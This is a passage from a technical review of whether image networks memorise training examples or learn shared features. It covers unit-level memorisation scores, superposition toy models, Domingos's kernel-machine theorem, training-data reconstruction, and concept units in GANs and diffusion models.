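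Other evidence links UnitMem more closely to memorisation. When Wang and colleagues trained one unit further on a single image, its score rose from 0.75 to 0.83 while the other units' scores stayed the same, so the measure does respond to deliberately added memories. They also found that the images that most excited the highest-scoring units often had high leave-one-out scores. One of the most memorised images was the top image for five of these units. Shared features could also produce this pattern, because an unusual image is likely both to be memorised and to contain rare features.

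Another experiment used differential privacy during training, which limits how much any one image can influence the network. Stricter limits lowered the average UnitMem score, as expected if the score partly reflects memories of single images. But some units still scored high under the strictest limit. Either that limit was too loose to prevent memorization, or those units detect something rare.

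### What high-scoring units contribute

To find out what these units do, Wang and colleagues took an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and removed the highest-scoring units, the lowest-scoring units, or a random selection. They then measured how accurately a linear probe on the encoder's output classified images from three datasets.

| Units removed | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
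| Highest-scoring 10% of each layer | 53.0% | 63.8% | 50.9% |
| Random 10% of each layer | 58.1% | 67.0% | 55.7% |
| Lowest-scoring 10% of each layer | 62.6% | 72.3% | 59.3% |
| Highest-scoring 20% of each layer | 48.3% | 55.9% | 43.2% |
| Random 20% of each layer | 51.3% | 58.0% | 46.7% |
| Lowest-scoring 20% of each layer | 54.8% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Highest-scoring 10% of the whole encoder | 49.2% | 61.3% | 47.3% |
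| Random 10% of the whole encoder | 56.8% | 67.1% | 53.9% |
| Lowest-scoring 10% of the whole encoder | 62.6% | 72.3% | 59.3% |

Removing the highest-scoring units did the most damage in every case. The results were 1.3 to 3.7 standard deviations below the average for random removal, which varied from trial to trial. Wang and colleagues expected this because earlier researchers had argued that self-supervised encoders need to memorise to do well on new tasks.

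Removing the highest-scoring 10% of units in each layer lowered accuracy on SVHN by 14 percentage points, which is hard to explain if those units hold only memories of single images. SVHN consists of house numbers, which the encoder never trained on, while CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles. A unit that stored only a photograph of a frog would not respond to house numbers, so removing it would not change accuracy on them. The removed units must respond to something in the house numbers, which makes them at least partly detectors of shared features.

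Differences in how much units' responses vary between images explain the order of the rows more simply than memory does. A unit with a score near 0 responds about equally to every image, so it doesn't help a probe tell them apart. Some of the lowest-scoring units may also be dead, meaning they never fire, so removing them has no effect. Units that respond strongly to some images and weakly to others carry more information for nearly any task, and UnitMem gives them higher scores whether or not they have memorised anything.

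The comparison of networks trained on CIFAR-100 also suggests that the self-supervised encoder did not fill its units with memories of its training images. If it had, it should have transferred worse to new datasets than the supervised network. Its accuracy was instead higher on STL-10, at 48.7% against 46.1%, and higher by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Wang and colleagues give the same reason for this, that units tuned to classes are less general.

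LayerMem still provides evidence that the encoders contain memories, and a single unit could both detect a rare feature and help to store an image. But UnitMem doesn't show which units help to store images.

### Rare photographs

A rare feature and a memory are hardest to tell apart when the training set contains only one example of something. Feldman's long-tail theory of memorisation starts from such cases. Most photograph collections include many rare types, such as an unusual breed or an odd viewpoint. When a type appears only once in training, a network can't distinguish that example from a mistake, so it has to memorise the labels of both to do well when rare types appear again.

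Feldman and Zhang tested this by measuring a training image's influence on a test image. Influence is calculated like the memorisation score, but for predicting the test image's label instead of the training image's. They looked for pairs of the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15. ImageNet contained 1,641 such pairs, CIFAR-100 had 1,015, and MNIST, where the digits vary little, had 35. Of the 1,462 ImageNet test images in these pairs, 1,298 depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts for rare types.

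The researchers then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and trained again. Accuracy on the test images in those pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. So memorising these training images helped almost only with the few test images that resembled them.

Some of that help comes only from recognising the same picture. Influences above 0.4 almost always involved near duplicates or photographs taken in the same session. But more than 80% of the influences were lower, and in most of those pairs the two images looked very similar without coming from the same set. To benefit, the network has to respond to something the two photographs have in common, but the influence score doesn't show whether it has learned a shared feature or matched a memory. If it would respond in the same way to other photographs of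 that type, it has learned a shared feature from one example, like the lorry detector in the invented example. It has only matched a memory if it responds because the test image happens to lie close to a stored picture and for no other reason.

Memorised images can be valuable even though erasing memories raised accuracy on new images in two experiments, by 3.4 points for example-tied dropout on CIFAR-10 and by 4.7 points for the curvature edit. In both, 10% of the training labels were wrong or random, and forgetting those can only help. Example-tied dropout also erased the network's memories of 9% of its correctly labelled CIFAR-10 training images, and Maini and colleagues found that most of these were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset. If all the labels were correct, there would be fewer harmful memories to erase, and losing rare types would matter more.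 Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting memorisation would then do most harm to groups with few examples in the training set.

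## When theory predicts stored examples and when it predicts features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in photographs, so it is hard to use them to measure how many examples a network needs before it learns a shared feature. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) instead used artificial data with features they had defined. Their small networks represented either single examples or features, depending on the size of the training set. A theorem by Pedro Domingos seems to rule out this difference, because it describes every network trained in the usual way as comparing new inputs with its training examples.

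### Ten thousand features in two units

Each input in the toy model is a list of 10,000 numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent from 99.9% of inputs and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1, so a typical input has about ten active features. The researchers rescale each input $x$ to length 1. The network squeezes it into two numbers, $h$, and tries to rebuild it from them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{\top}h + b)$$

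Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature in the two-dimensional middle layer. Training minimises the average squared difference between $x$ and $x'$ over $T$ training examples.

To measure how much of the layer a training example has to itself, Henighan and colleagues define its dimensionality as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i\cdot h_j)^2}$$

where $h_i$ is the point in the layer that represents example $i$, and $\hat h_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The result is 1 if no other example has any component in that direction, and it falls as more examples share the direction. The same formula applied to the columns of $W$ gives the dimensionality of a feature.

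With small training sets, the columns of $W$ were scattered irregularly, but the points $h_i$ formed a regular polygon with one corner for each training example. Each example had a dimensionality of $2/T$, or 0.4 for a set of five.

It is easiest to see why a polygon works when no two training examples share an active feature. Let the corners lie at distance $r$ from the centre, and let $\theta_{ij}$ be the angle between corners $i$ and $j$. If $W = \sum_i h_i x_i^{\top}$, and feature $k$ is active only in example $i$ with strength $x_{ik}$, a suitable offset $b_k$ makes the network's output for that feature on example $j$

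$$x'_k = \max\!\big(0,\; r^2 x_{ik}\,[\cos\theta_{ij} - \cos(2\pi/T)]\big)$$

Neighbouring corners are $2\pi/T$ apart, so the bracket is zero for neighbours, negative for more distant corners and positive only when $j = i$. With $r^2 = 1/(1-\cos(2\pi/T))$, the output is exactly $x_{ik}$. Two units can therefore store any number of such examples, given unlimited numerical precision. Both units help store nearly every example, so a search for units that respond to a single example would find nothing.

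With large training sets, the network arranged five features in a pentagon, like the one Elhage and colleagues had found with five features, and largely ignored the other 9,995. Each of the five had a dimensionality somewhat below 0.4, probably because the small contributions of the ignored features add up. Most examples contain at most one of the five, so the examples also formed a pentagon, but each corner now corresponded to a feature that many examples share.

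### The disorder between

In the original experiments, neither pattern was clear between roughly 700 and 5,000 training examples. Error on new data also rose in this range before falling again, which is known as double descent. Double descent appeared in averages over four random training sets of each size, so it was not an accident of one set.

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan corrected this account in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*. They tried many learning rates and found that the disorder came from training runs that had failed to reach the best solution. Memorising gave the lowest training error up to about 500,000 examples, and general features fit the training set better beyond that. The memorising solution itself changed above about 1,000 examples, where too many examples overlapped to be stored exactly and the network increasingly stored clusters of examples with features in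 common.

A cluster falls between a stored example and a shared feature. If a network represents forty similar lorry photographs with one direction, that direction may also respond to a new lorry. The correction therefore weakens the idea of a sudden switch from stored examples to shared features, although the training error still showed an abrupt crossover at 500,000.

### Ten occurrences, and repeated examples

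In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the original experiments and tested two possible explanations for the dataset size at which general features appear. The first was that the network runs out of room to store separate examples. If so, a stronger penalty on large weights should make general features appear with less data, but it made no difference. The second was that each feature has to occur several times, alongside different features, before the network can distinguish it from them. Jermyn varied how often features occurred, and the networks learned general features once each had appeared about ten times, whatever its frequency.

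At the original frequency of one in a thousand, a feature occurs ten times in about 10,000 examples. The rule was less exact in networks with more than two hidden dimensions. It also describes the solution that training usually finds, not the one that fits best. The general solution starts to fit better than the memorising one at 500,000 examples, in which a feature occurs about 500 times.

In the other experiment, Jermyn repeated one example within a large training set. Two or three copies had no visible effect. When one example appeared five times among 30,000, the network gave it its own direction alongside four general features and no longer represented the fifth. With more than five different repeated examples, the network represented five of them and none of the general features.

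A rough calculation explains why. Let $N$ be the number of features, $q$ the chance that a feature is active and $A$ its typical strength. Learning one feature reduces the total error by about $ATq$, because the feature occurs in $Tq$ examples. An example has about $Nq$ active features, so memorising one that appears $R$ times saves about $RNAq$. Memorising is worth more when

$$R > \frac{T}{N}$$

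In the experiments, the number of copies needed for memorisation was roughly $0.4\,T/N$ when the training set was large compared with the number of features, and more than $T/N$ when it was smaller. If photographs behave similarly, a number of copies that leads to memorisation in a small collection could have no effect in a much larger one. The result also shows that the same two units can represent a stored example and general features at once.

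### From the toy model to real networks

Henighan and colleagues call their account of memorisation naive and expect it to be too simple. They say the most obvious open question is whether it applies to real networks at all. In *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, Hobbhahn (2023) reproduced the transition with 1,000 features, each ten times as frequent, and found that it occurred with training sets a tenth of the size, as Jermyn's rule predicts. The transition also appeared in networks with a more standard design and with the error measure used for classifiers, but always on artificial data.

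Olah tried a real dataset, using a network with 512 hidden units trained on handwritten digits. A memorised digit probably also activates general features, so Olah searched all directions $u$ in the layer for the one most specific to each image:

$$D_i^{*} = \max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\; \frac{(h_i^{\top}u)^2}{\sum_{m}(h_m^{\top}u)^2}$$

Most images had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher, and these tended to look strange. The scores add up to at most 512, so if Olah used all 60,000 training images, the average was below 0.01. The outliers would then be near the maximum of 1, so some direction would get most of its squared response from a single image.

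Olah calls the test "far from conclusive". A strange digit could score equally high in a network that never trained on it, just because it has an unusual combination of strokes. Comparing networks trained with and without the image would settle whether training on it causes the high score. The same comparison would settle this question for the single-image scores that Wang and colleagues gave to units.

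### Domingos's theorem

The toy experiments predict stored examples in some conditions and features in others. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that networks always predict from stored examples. A kernel machine keeps its training examples $x_i$ and compares each new input $x$ with all of them:

$$y(x) = b + \sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

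The kernel $K$ measures similarity, and the coefficient $a_i$ sets how much example $i$ counts. According to Domingos, deep networks work approximately this way and do not discover new representations of the data. In the slides of a later talk, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, he describes a network's weights as "a superposition of the training examples", meaning a weighted sum.

The proof starts from gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly moves the weights $w$ a small distance in the direction that reduces the total error $L = \sum_i \ell_i$ fastest. If the steps are infinitely small, the weights follow a smooth path:

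$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla_w L$$

By the chain rule, the output for any input $x$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt} = \nabla_w y(x)\cdot\frac{dw}{dt} = -\sum_i \ell_i'\;K_t(x,x_i), \qquad K_t(x,x_i) = \nabla_w y(x)\cdot\nabla_w y(x_i)$$

Here $\ell_i'$ is the derivative of the error on example $i$ with respect to the network's output. The kernel $K_t$ measures how much a change of weights that raises the output for $x_i$ also raises it for $x$. If training on one spaniel photograph also raises the "spaniel" score of another, the two are similar in this sense. Adding up the changes over training gives

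$$y(x) = y_0(x) - \sum_i \int \ell_i'\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt$$

where $y_0$ is the output before training. To make this look like a kernel machine, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the "path kernel", $K(x,x_i) = \int K_t(x,x_i)\,dt$. The coefficient becomes

$$a_i(x) = -\,\frac{\int \ell_i'\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt}{\int K_t(x,x_i)\,dt}$$

### Coefficients that depend on the query

A kernel machine uses the same coefficients for every new input, but $a_i(x)$ depends on $x$. Suppose $-\ell_i'$ for one training picture is 1 during the first half of training and 0.2 during the second. That picture's coefficient is then 1 for a new picture that resembles it only during the first half, and 0.2 for one that resembles it only during the second.

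Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and prefer to end the derivation at the integral. They point out that, strictly speaking, the proof shows that the output's rate of change is a kernel machine at each moment.

Domingos answers in his talk slides that the coefficients depend on $x$ "only through kernels", and that one can move $\ell_i'$ inside the kernel to make every coefficient $-1$. However, a kernel must give the same value when its two inputs are swapped, and the new version generally doesn't, because it weights the similarity by the error on the training picture but not by the error on the new one. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) raise the same problem with a related proposal by Chen and colleagues.

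Bell and colleagues also found a version that is exact for steps of any size. Between two successive sets of weights, $w_s$ and $w_{s+1}$, they hold the gradient for the training example fixed and average the gradient for the new input along the straight line between them:

$$y(x) = b + \sum_s\sum_i a_{i,s}\int_0^1 \nabla_w y_{s,t}(x)\cdot\nabla_w y_{s,0}(x_i)\,dt$$

Here $t$ marks the position along the line. This is a sum of many kernel machines, one per training step, and it reduces to a single one if the coefficients $a_{i,s}$ stay constant. They stay constant for a classifier that outputs the logarithms of its class probabilities, because the error is then minus the output for the correct class, and its derivative with respect to that output is always $-1$. The network must also start with the same output for every image, which Bell and colleagues ensure by setting the last layer's weights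 to zero.

The objection about coefficients can therefore be answered for many classifiers. The kernel in this exact version is unusual because it treats the same picture differently depending on whether it is a training example or a new input.

### Finite learning rates

Real training takes steps of finite size and usually computes each one from a random batch of examples. Bell and colleagues found that, at practical step sizes, training departs far enough from the smooth path to cause significant errors in earlier versions of the formula. Courtois and colleagues showed that the error grows with the sum of the squared step sizes and vanishes for linear models.

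Guo, He and Morel extended the formula to more realistic training in two 2026 papers. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* proves versions for random batches and for several common training methods, including Adam. These give the network's average output over the random choice of batches, up to an error that shrinks with the step size. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* calculates the next correction. Part of this correction is another comparison with the training examples, which gives more weight to directions in which the training error curves sharply. Random batches add a term that depends on how much the gradients vary from batch to batch.

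Both papers assume smooth networks, which excludes the $\max(0,\cdot)$ units described in the first section. Still, finite steps are a weak objection to Domingos, because they add terms to the formula without removing the comparison with training examples. The version by Bell and colleagues doesn't need a small-step approximation.

### A kernel that training has changed

The claim that networks do not discover representations depends on where the kernel comes from. If the kernel, which measures similarity between examples, were fixed before training, a network could only reuse the training examples through it. This happens in an idealised network with infinitely many units per layer, whose kernel does not change during training. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021) show in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* that such a network only combines random features and can't learn new ones. The kernel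 of a finite-width network changes as the network learns features from the data, so they conclude that finite-width networks are not kernel methods.

Courtois and colleagues derive a result that shows where learned features enter the formula. If the last layer computes a weighted sum of the activations $p_t(x)$ below it plus an offset, then

$$K_t(x,x_i) = 1 + p_t(x)\cdot p_t(x_i) + \text{terms from the earlier layers}$$

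Two pictures are therefore similar partly because they activate the same units. If those units detect wheels and windows, a new picture of a lorry will be similar to every training picture with wheels and windows. If each unit fires on only one training photograph, this part of the similarity is zero for the new picture. The theorem holds in both cases, so it isn't evidence for either.

Guo and colleagues measured such a change in networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, where the kernel came to group images by class. In his June 2026 slides, *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, Morel reports that a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 separated those digits well but did not form distinct groups for 5 to 9. So the learned similarity extends to new images only in some directions, as expected of learned features.

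In his slides, Domingos says the kernel can be "predefined or learned". If training shapes the kernel, a network can be a kernel machine and still learn representations, so the theorem does not support the claim that networks only memorise.

The formula also describes networks that behave in opposite ways, so it can't show which of them learned something general. It applies both to the classifier Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels, which did well on new images, and to the one they trained on random labels, which did no better than guessing. It also applies to the networks Courtois and colleagues trained to fill the gaps between pairs of marks on a line, which showed a similar contrast. Networks above a certain width learned the exact rule from lines with 10 marks and applied it almost perfectly to lines with 20, while narrower ones of the same design did not find the rule unless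 they started very close to the solution.

### A weight vector that is both

A linear model shows most clearly how one set of weights can be a sum of training examples and a general feature at the same time. Let $y(x) = w\cdot x$, with $w$ starting at zero. The gradient of the output is the picture $x$ itself, so every training step adds multiples of the training pictures to the weights. After training,

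$$w = \sum_i c_i x_i, \qquad y(x) = w\cdot x = \sum_i c_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

The kernel is just $x_i\cdot x$, it never changes, and the coefficients don't depend on the query. Domingos's description is therefore exactly right here.

Take pictures with only two pixels, left and right, and train the model to output the left brightness minus the right. Here are two training sets with no picture in common:

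| Training pictures (left, right) | Correct outputs | Coefficients $c_i$ | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, 2) | 2 and −1 | 0.6 and −0.8 | (1, −1) |
| (2, 1) and (1, 3) | 1 and −2 | 0.8 and −0.6 | (1, −1) |

Both sets produce the same weights, (1, −1), which make a simple edge detector. For a new picture (5, 1), the weights give $5 - 1 = 4$. Comparing the picture with the first training set also gives $0.6\times16 - 0.8\times7 = 4$. But nobody could tell from the weights which pictures the model had trained on.

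Leave-one-out memorisation can also be zero in such a model. If one of the four training pictures is removed, the other three still determine the weights, and the model gives the correct output for the missing picture. The sum can therefore include a contribution from every picture even though removing any single picture would not change the result.

Roberts and colleagues describe the same two views of a linear model. One method keeps the weights and discards the training data, and the other keeps the data and compares each new input with it. Both give identical outputs. A deployed network uses the first method, since it computes its output from its final weights alone. Evaluating Domingos's formula for a deep network requires the training pictures and the weights from every stage of training. The formula describes how the output came about, not a search through those pictures by the finished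 network.

Guo and colleagues defend a broader use of the word "memory" that covers any information from the examples that training stores in the weights and the network later retrieves through learned similarities. The edge detector is a memory in that sense, but it is not a per-example memory as defined in the first section, because no part of it is useful mainly for one picture.

### When pictures can be recovered from the weights

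The linear model can also store a picture. If it trains on a single photograph, the formula gives $w = c_1x_1$, so the weights are a copy of that photograph at a different brightness. With two photographs, the weights are a blend of both. *Training Data Reconstruction* (2024) explains why such weights reveal little about the training images. If a linear model fits its labels exactly, its weights supply one equation per output for each training image, but each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 unknown values. With one output, countless sets of images would therefore fit the same weights.

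In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim and colleagues (2022) recovered dozens of training images from the weights of small deep classifiers by searching for images whose gradients add up to the weights. At most three or four of the 1,000 first-layer weight vectors looked like a training image, so most of the recovered images were not visible in any single unit. According to *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023), the theory behind the method implies that the final weights depend only on the examples closest to the boundary between classes, so being in the training set is not enough to make an image recoverable this way.

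Whether a network can store its training images also depends on how many weights it has. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) reports recovering 100 CIFAR-10 training images that looked identical to the originals. The network's last layer had four weights for every number in the training images, about 1.2 million in total, and the method also used the layer's starting weights. GoogLeNet has only about five weights for each training photograph, and each photograph contains about 150,000 numbers. It might store a few photographs in detail, but it has far too few weights to store them all.

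A network can therefore be made from its training examples without storing them. Domingos's theorem applies to both the edge detector and the copied photograph, so telling them apart requires evidence about the particular network, such as whether someone can recover a training image from it or whether its output changes when that image is left out of training.

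## Concepts found inside image generators

A generator computes its picture from its activations, so a researcher can change a unit and see whether a tree appears or disappears. The same change in a classifier only shifts some scores. These experiments began with GANs and moved on to diffusion models.

### Matching units to objects in generated pictures

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied GANs that had each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms. Write the generator as $x = f(r)$, where $r$ is the list of activations in one layer and $x$ is the finished picture. The activations must contain everything the picture shows. What the researchers wanted to know was whether an object depends on a few units or is mixed into all of them. Their method has five steps:

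1. Generate pictures from random numbers and record every unit's activation at every position.
2. Have a segmentation network, which trained on labelled photographs, outline the objects in each picture.
3. Compare each unit's activation map with the outlines, using the overlap score from Network Dissection.
4. Set a group of units to zero and generate the same pictures again.
5. Set the same units to a high value $k$, the average activation where the object appears, and generate the pictures once more.

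One unit in a dining-room generator had an overlap score of 0.34 with tables, well above the usual cut-off of 0.04 or 0.05. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In the layer containing that unit, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. Object units were most common in the middle layers. The first layer had almost none, and units from the tenth layer on matched materials, edges and colours. This is roughly the reverse of the order in a classifier. The project page for *GAN Dissection* lists some individual units in the church generator, including unit 365 for trees and unit 43 for domes.

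The segmentation network limits what the method can find. In a check on 512 units of a living-room generator, people looked at each unit's top-activating images and agreed on a word for 201 of the units. The method gave confident labels to 154 of those, and raters accepted 149 of the labels. It had no confident label for the other 47, partly because the network's vocabulary was too small to cover concepts such as the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, which one unit produced. The method also gave false labels when the generated images were poor. In distorted bedrooms from an older GAN, it reported units for sky and ground.

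### Switching units off

Bau and colleagues (2020) took a generator of church pictures and removed the 20 units that best matched trees. Across 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same. Where a tree had stood in front of a church, the new picture showed walls and windows. A photograph of a church behind a tree doesn't show the hidden wall, so the generator can't have copied the whole new picture from that photograph. It could still have taken the wall from another photograph of the same church.

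Windows were harder to remove in some scenes than in others. In conference rooms, Bau and colleagues erased most windows, people and curtains by switching off 20 units for each type of object, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as conference-room chairs. The researchers suggest that a generator learns which objects are optional, and nearly every bedroom has a window. Alternatively, units other than the 20 they switched off may also produce windows. The 2020 study found some support for this in a kitchen generator. The activation of one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but some large windows appeared without that activation.

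Some shared features correspond to visible flaws rather than objects. In work by Bau and colleagues, a person took about ten minutes to pick out 20 units that were active where pictures had such flaws. Switching these units off lowered the pictures' distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged, at 43.17.

### Adding a door where there was none

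Removal shows that the picture needs the units, and insertion shows what the units can produce. Bau and colleagues combined the two in one number. If $s_c$ is the share of pixels that show object $c$, and $x_i$ and $x_a$ are the pictures with the units switched on and off, the effect is

$$\delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]}{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x)]}$$

If doors cover 12% of the tested places with the units on, 1% with them off and 2% in the unchanged pictures, the effect is $(0.12-0.01)/0.02 = 5.5$. There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, so the researchers couldn't try every set. They gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted the weights to increase $\delta$, and kept the 20 units with the largest weights.

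They then switched on 20 door units at single positions in generated churches. A door usually appeared when the position was on a building, most easily where there was already a window, but almost nothing happened in the sky or on a tree. The 2020 study repeated this at every position in 10,000 pictures, with the same result. The inserted values were identical each time, yet the doors differed in size, angle, material and style to suit the building. The change also grew through later layers when it was made near a building, and had much less effect near trees and sky.

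A matching label can't show that a generator has learned a shared feature. If a generator only reproduced 50 stored photographs of churches, a unit that was active wherever those photographs showed a door would still overlap well with doors and get the label. Inserting a door is a stronger test because it makes the generator produce a picture it would not otherwise have made. A stored door should keep its own colour and proportions, but the inserted doors took theirs from the surroundings, so the 20 units specify something closer to "door here" than to one particular door.

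Later layers could still retrieve a fitting door from a stock of stored ones, and ruling that out would require searching the 1.26 million training photographs for matches. The generator also did not put doors in the sky. This is good evidence that it has learned where doors belong, but it limits how freely its features combine, and the new combinations were all of a familiar kind.

### Matching units across networks

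If a unit stands for something many pictures share, other networks might well have a unit for it too. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for such matches between three GANs and five classifiers and encoders, which had trained with class labels, with captions or with no labels. For each dataset, they generated 1,600 pictures with a GAN, fed them to the other networks and compared every pair of units by

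$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,p}\frac{u_{ip}-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{v_{ip}-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

where $u_{ip}$ is the activation of unit $u$ at position $p$ of picture $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each unit's mean and standard deviation, and $N$ is the number of terms. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches.

The method typically found about 50 concepts per dataset. For the tench, a fish often held by an angler in ImageNet's photographs, these included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, contours, and skin tone. The method did not use a segmentation network, so it could find concepts that nobody had labelled.

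Most of these networks were trained on ImageNet, so in principle units in two of them could match because both networks stored the same photograph. That is less likely to explain the matches with CLIP, which was trained on other pictures. Matched units can also respond to context instead of the concept itself. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, matched units in two networks responded where the tongue would have been.

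The researchers also used matched units to edit pictures, for instance to empty a glass of beer. They searched for new random inputs that would give the units the desired activations, because setting the units directly left visible flaws in large GANs. This search may also change many other units, so these edits are weaker evidence about the matched units than inserting a door is. The published examples also don't show how often the edits fail.

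The 2023 method failed on diffusion models. The researchers suspected that the noisy picture entering each step determines the result more than any single unit does. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found matches with diffusion models that produce a picture in one step, using 50,000 generated pictures and three families of image encoder. The number of matches grew with the number of units $n$ approximately as

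$$R = c\,n^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.5 < \alpha < 0.7$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, ten times as many units give four times as many matches, so the share of units with a match falls to 40% of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues propose that important features get their own units, which recur across networks, while the remaining features stay in superposition, arranged differently in each network. This would explain the growing share of unmatched units, though those units could instead store memories of single pictures. When a language model judged OpenCLIP units by their top 20 pictures, it rated matched units as more coherent in larger networks and unmatched units as less coherent. This result agrees with the proposed explanation but doesn't test whether any unmatched unit stores a picture.

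### Reading and moving the foreground in Stable Diffusion

Researchers have also looked for concepts in directions across many units of a diffusion model. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, to test whether it represents the layout of a scene even though it was never given depth information. One probe separated the main object from the background, and another estimated how near each part of the scene was.

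The researchers generated 1,000 pictures, each in 15 denoising steps, and removed those that were corrupted or unsuitable for the test. Of the remaining 617, they used 246 for training and 371 for testing. Other networks supplied the correct answers by tracing the main object and estimating depth in the finished pictures. The object probe applies the same weights at every position, so it can't simply learn where objects usually are. In a layer with 1,280 features, the probe has 2,560 weights and is trained on about 63,000 positions.

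They scored the object probe with the Dice coefficient, $2|A\cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$, where $A$ is the predicted area and $B$ is the correct one. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels. Probing the decoder shows how much of the layout can be read from the compressed picture alone.

| Probed network | Denoising step | Main object (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (error, lower is better) |
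|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| The same network with random weights, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Decoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Decoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The probe could outline the main object as early as the second step, when the picture still looked like noise to a person and the tracing network found nothing in it. This result is consistent with both shared features and stored examples, since a generator reproducing a stored photograph would also set the layout early.

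In a more telling experiment, Chen and colleagues shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels both vertically and horizontally, in pictures 512 pixels wide. They then adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. Over 1,855 attempts, the object in the new picture overlapped with the shifted outline at a median Dice of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original object. The same kind of edit for depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

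The edit changed the picture as well as the probe's output, so the network uses the information the probe reads. The probe was trained on other pictures, yet the edit worked on people, vehicles and furniture. There would be no reason to expect this if the network stored each picture separately. The researchers scored every attempt, so the result doesn't depend on well-chosen examples. However, the prompts came from a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, so some of the test pictures, though new to the probe, may have resembled pictures in the generator's training data.

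### The same edit on many pictures

Moving an object takes a new calculation for each picture, but Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) found directions that can be reused across pictures. They found them in a U-Net, a common design for diffusion models that shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. The directions are in the bottleneck, the layer where the grid is smallest. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) gives an example in which adding the difference between two sets of bottleneck activations to those of another face makes that face smile.

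The editing rule needs some care. At step $t$, the network predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the current picture $x_t$, and the program uses this prediction twice:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\underbrace{\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}}_{P_t:\ \text{estimate of the finished picture}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon}_{D_t:\ \text{noise put back}}$$

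Here $\bar\alpha_t$ rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. If an edit changes the prediction by $\Delta\epsilon$ in both places, the effects nearly cancel. With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.50$ and $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.52$, the first term changes by $-0.721\,\Delta\epsilon$ and the second by $+0.693\,\Delta\epsilon$, which leaves only 4% of the effect. Kwon and colleagues therefore changed the bottleneck activations $h_t$ for the first term only:

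$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t(h_t+\Delta h_t) + D_t(h_t)$$

The edit applies during the early steps. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that the broad content of the picture forms during these steps. The method is still in use, for example in *GeoNaviDiff* (2026). *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) applied it to artists' styles and found that pictures in different styles formed separate clusters in the bottleneck at all four noise levels it plotted.

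If the network stored each face as an unrelated pattern, the difference between two faces would not apply to a third. A direction that adds a smile to many faces is therefore a good candidate for a shared feature. However, the bottleneck doesn't completely determine the picture, because fine detail can reach the output by other routes. That could include detail from a particular training photograph.

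### Sparse autoencoders across layers and steps

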